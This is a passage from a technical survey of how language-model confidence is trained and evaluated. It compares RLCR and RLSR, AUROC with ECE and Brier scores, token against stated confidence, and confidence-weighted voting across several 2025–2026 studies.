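| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.46 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.41 |

RLSR was better for selection, and RLCR was better calibrated. The same was true after training on mathematics, but the differences were smaller (AURCs of 0.24 and 0.26).

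Luo and colleagues also compared confidences on questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong. RLCR's average confidence was 0.45 when it was right and 0.39 when it was wrong, while RLSR's was 0.89 when it was right and 0.52 when it was wrong. The RLCR model had become something like the base-rate reporter. It was well calibrated, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

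The Brier score doesn't reward this. If RLCR had reported truthful confidence, it would have earned a better reward and put its answers in the best possible order. RLSR's advantage therefore comes from what training achieved, not from which confidence estimates the reward makes optimal.

RLSR's reward also has a weakness. The total reward over a batch is highest when the answers are ranked by their probability of success, p. But training updates each answer according to its own reward, which is on average (2p − 1) times its weight. Moving an answer up the ranking therefore raises its expected reward whenever p is above one half and lowers it whenever p is below. A model that fully followed this incentive would state the highest confidence for every answer more likely right than wrong and the lowest for the rest, much as the absolute-difference rule encourages, and would lose the order within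 each group. The trained models didn't reach this extreme, but longer training might not keep improving the order.

Luo and colleagues tested the models on medical exam questions and wanted at least 75% of the answers given to be correct. They chose a confidence cutoff for each model on 1,272 questions and applied it to 1,273 others. The model trained on correctness couldn't reach 75% with any cutoff, and temperature scaling didn't help because it left the order of the confidence estimates unchanged. RLCR answered 1.4% of the new questions with 72.2% accuracy, and RLSR answered 3.0% with 78.9% accuracy.

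These percentages are 13 right answers out of 18 for RLCR and 30 out of 38 for RLSR. One more right answer would have put RLCR above the target, so this test is weak evidence about which model is more reliable. It does show that both models could answer only a few questions at that level.

### Judging by AUROC

Researchers who compare different sources of confidence often judge only how well each one orders answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using AUROC instead of ECE or the Brier score. The first is that models often state confidence on the wrong scale. The second is that agreement between several sampled answers isn't naturally a probability. With two samples, for example, the share that agree with the chosen answer can only be 0.5 or 1. Either signal may order answers well and still be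 poorly calibrated.

They tested three models that reason at length before answering, on 17 question sets. The table gives the average AUROC for stated confidence, agreement, and their plain average.

| Subject | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Average of both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
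| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Combining both signals from two samples worked better than using either signal alone from eight. Each test judged the most common answer among the samples, which can change as more are added, so part of the gain from more samples may come from better answers.

Scale matters again when the two signals are combined. Suppose one answer has an agreement of 1 and a stated confidence of 0.60, and another has an agreement of 0.50 and a stated confidence of 0.95. Their averages are 0.80 and 0.73, so the first ranks higher. If the model had used a wider scale and stated confidences of 0.20 and 0.90 instead, the averages would be 0.60 and 0.70, and the second would rank higher. Stated confidence would have the same AUROC on either scale, but the combination might not. AUROC is still a fair way to compare the two signals with each other.

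### The same answer in a different context

Differences in scale don't affect a comparison by AUROC, but other choices about how to measure confidence can. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared stated confidence with *token confidence*, the average probability that a model gives to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. Token confidence depends on the text before the answer. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, and calculated token confidence after different texts, including the bare question and the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. The table averages 20 combinations of five models and four sets of questions.

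| Signal | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 | 0.444 |
| Token confidence, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.496 |
| Token confidence, after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 | 0.392 |

Stated confidence scores better on AUROC and AURC than token confidence read after the bare question, but worse than token confidence read after the original prompt. AUROC changed in the same direction in all 20 combinations. Rescaling can't affect AUROC, so the context must have changed how token confidence ranked the answers.

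Token confidence had almost the same average ECE in both contexts, but its ECE changed a lot in individual cases. Token confidence averaged 0.15 after the bare question, which was mostly too low, and 0.73 after the original prompt, which was always too high. Which context gave better calibration therefore depended largely on how often the model was right. The better signal changed in eight of the 20 combinations by ECE, eight by AUROC and six by AURC, counting only results outside sampling error.

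The wording of the instruction mattered more than the request for confidence. When Kim and Kang added only a request for a short guess, the average AUROC advantage of stated confidence fell from 0.153 to −0.019. Adding the full original prompt lowered it only slightly more, to −0.055.

AUROC was less sensitive than ECE to how answers were marked. When token confidence was read after the bare question, requiring answers to match the reference exactly changed the difference in ECE between the signals by 0.181 on average, but the difference in AUROC by only 0.033. Stricter marking lowers accuracy, which directly affects any measure that compares confidence with accuracy, as ECE does.

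Kim and Kang recommend reporting both kinds of measure along with the full prompt. A cutoff or recalibration function also has to come from the context where people will use it, because neither carries over to other contexts.

### Order between questions and within one

The rankings discussed so far compare answers to different questions. Someone with several answers to the same question needs to know which of them is best. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a signal can be excellent for ranking answers to different questions but useless for choosing among answers to the same one.

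Suppose a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and states a confidence of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for the rest. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the AUROC is 0.95 and the Brier score is 0.048. But all the answers to a given question have the same confidence, so the confidence doesn't help in choosing among them.

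Such a choice arises in *self-consistency*, where a model answers a question many times and the most common answer is used. Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's confidence in it. They tested nine models on four sets of reasoning questions, with four sources of confidence. The saving in the table is the reduction in the number of answers when a weighted vote of ten replaces an ordinary vote of the same accuracy. Within-question order is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question. The ECE and Brier score were calculated after temperature scaling.

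| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | Within-question order | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of stating 1 when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated source helped least and the second-best calibrated helped most, so calibration predicted the savings poorly in either direction. The Brier score didn't predict them either. Ranking the sources by within-question order gave the same ranking as the savings, although with four sources this would happen by chance one time in 24.

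The result of a weighted vote depends on more than the order of the confidences, because the vote adds them up. If two answers of "A" each have a confidence of 0.6 and one answer of "B" has 0.9, A wins by 1.2 to 0.9. Squaring every confidence keeps the order but makes B win by 0.81 to 0.72. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore adjusted the scale on a tenth of the questions, which raised the saving for the best source from 32% to 46%. Even for voting, a user needs labelled cases to find a good scale.

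Kim and Kang's results suggest that stated confidence is a weak guide to which of two answers to the same question is right. When they gave models a right answer and a plausible wrong one, stated confidence in the right answer was only 0.056 higher on average. It was lower in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of the right answer with the standard form raised confidence by 0.114, about twice as much.

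Only one answer to a question can be right, so truthful confidences in different answers can't add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other subjects, though by less than after ordinary training. Weighting votes by RLCR's confidence still gave better accuracy than a plain vote or choosing the most confident answer.

Confidence can be used to rank questions or to rank solutions, and training can improve one ranking while making the other worse. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen2.5 model in three ways on the same math problems. One version learned from a stronger model's written solutions, one used reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, and one wrote its own solutions while learning from the stronger model's probabilities for each word. They measured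 how sharply each model's probabilities favored a few next words. They used the measurement from before the reasoning began to predict which questions the model would get right. They used the average over each solution to select the most confident tenth of the solutions, then took a vote among those.

| Training | AUROC between questions, before reasoning | Accuracy of a plain vote | Accuracy of a vote among the most confident tenth |
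|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Word probabilities | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning was the worst at ranking questions by confidence, but it was the only one whose confidence improved the vote. The two columns measure confidence at different moments, so they don't show that a single confidence estimate had both properties. Still, a developer who judged the three models by the first column would have rejected the one whose confidence was most useful for choosing among finished solutions.

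An AUROC of 0.320 is also useful. The AUROC was below one half on all four sets of problems, so the model's confidence before reasoning consistently tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Reversing the order would give 0.680, better than either of the other two, but a user would have to check some answers to know that the order needed reversing.
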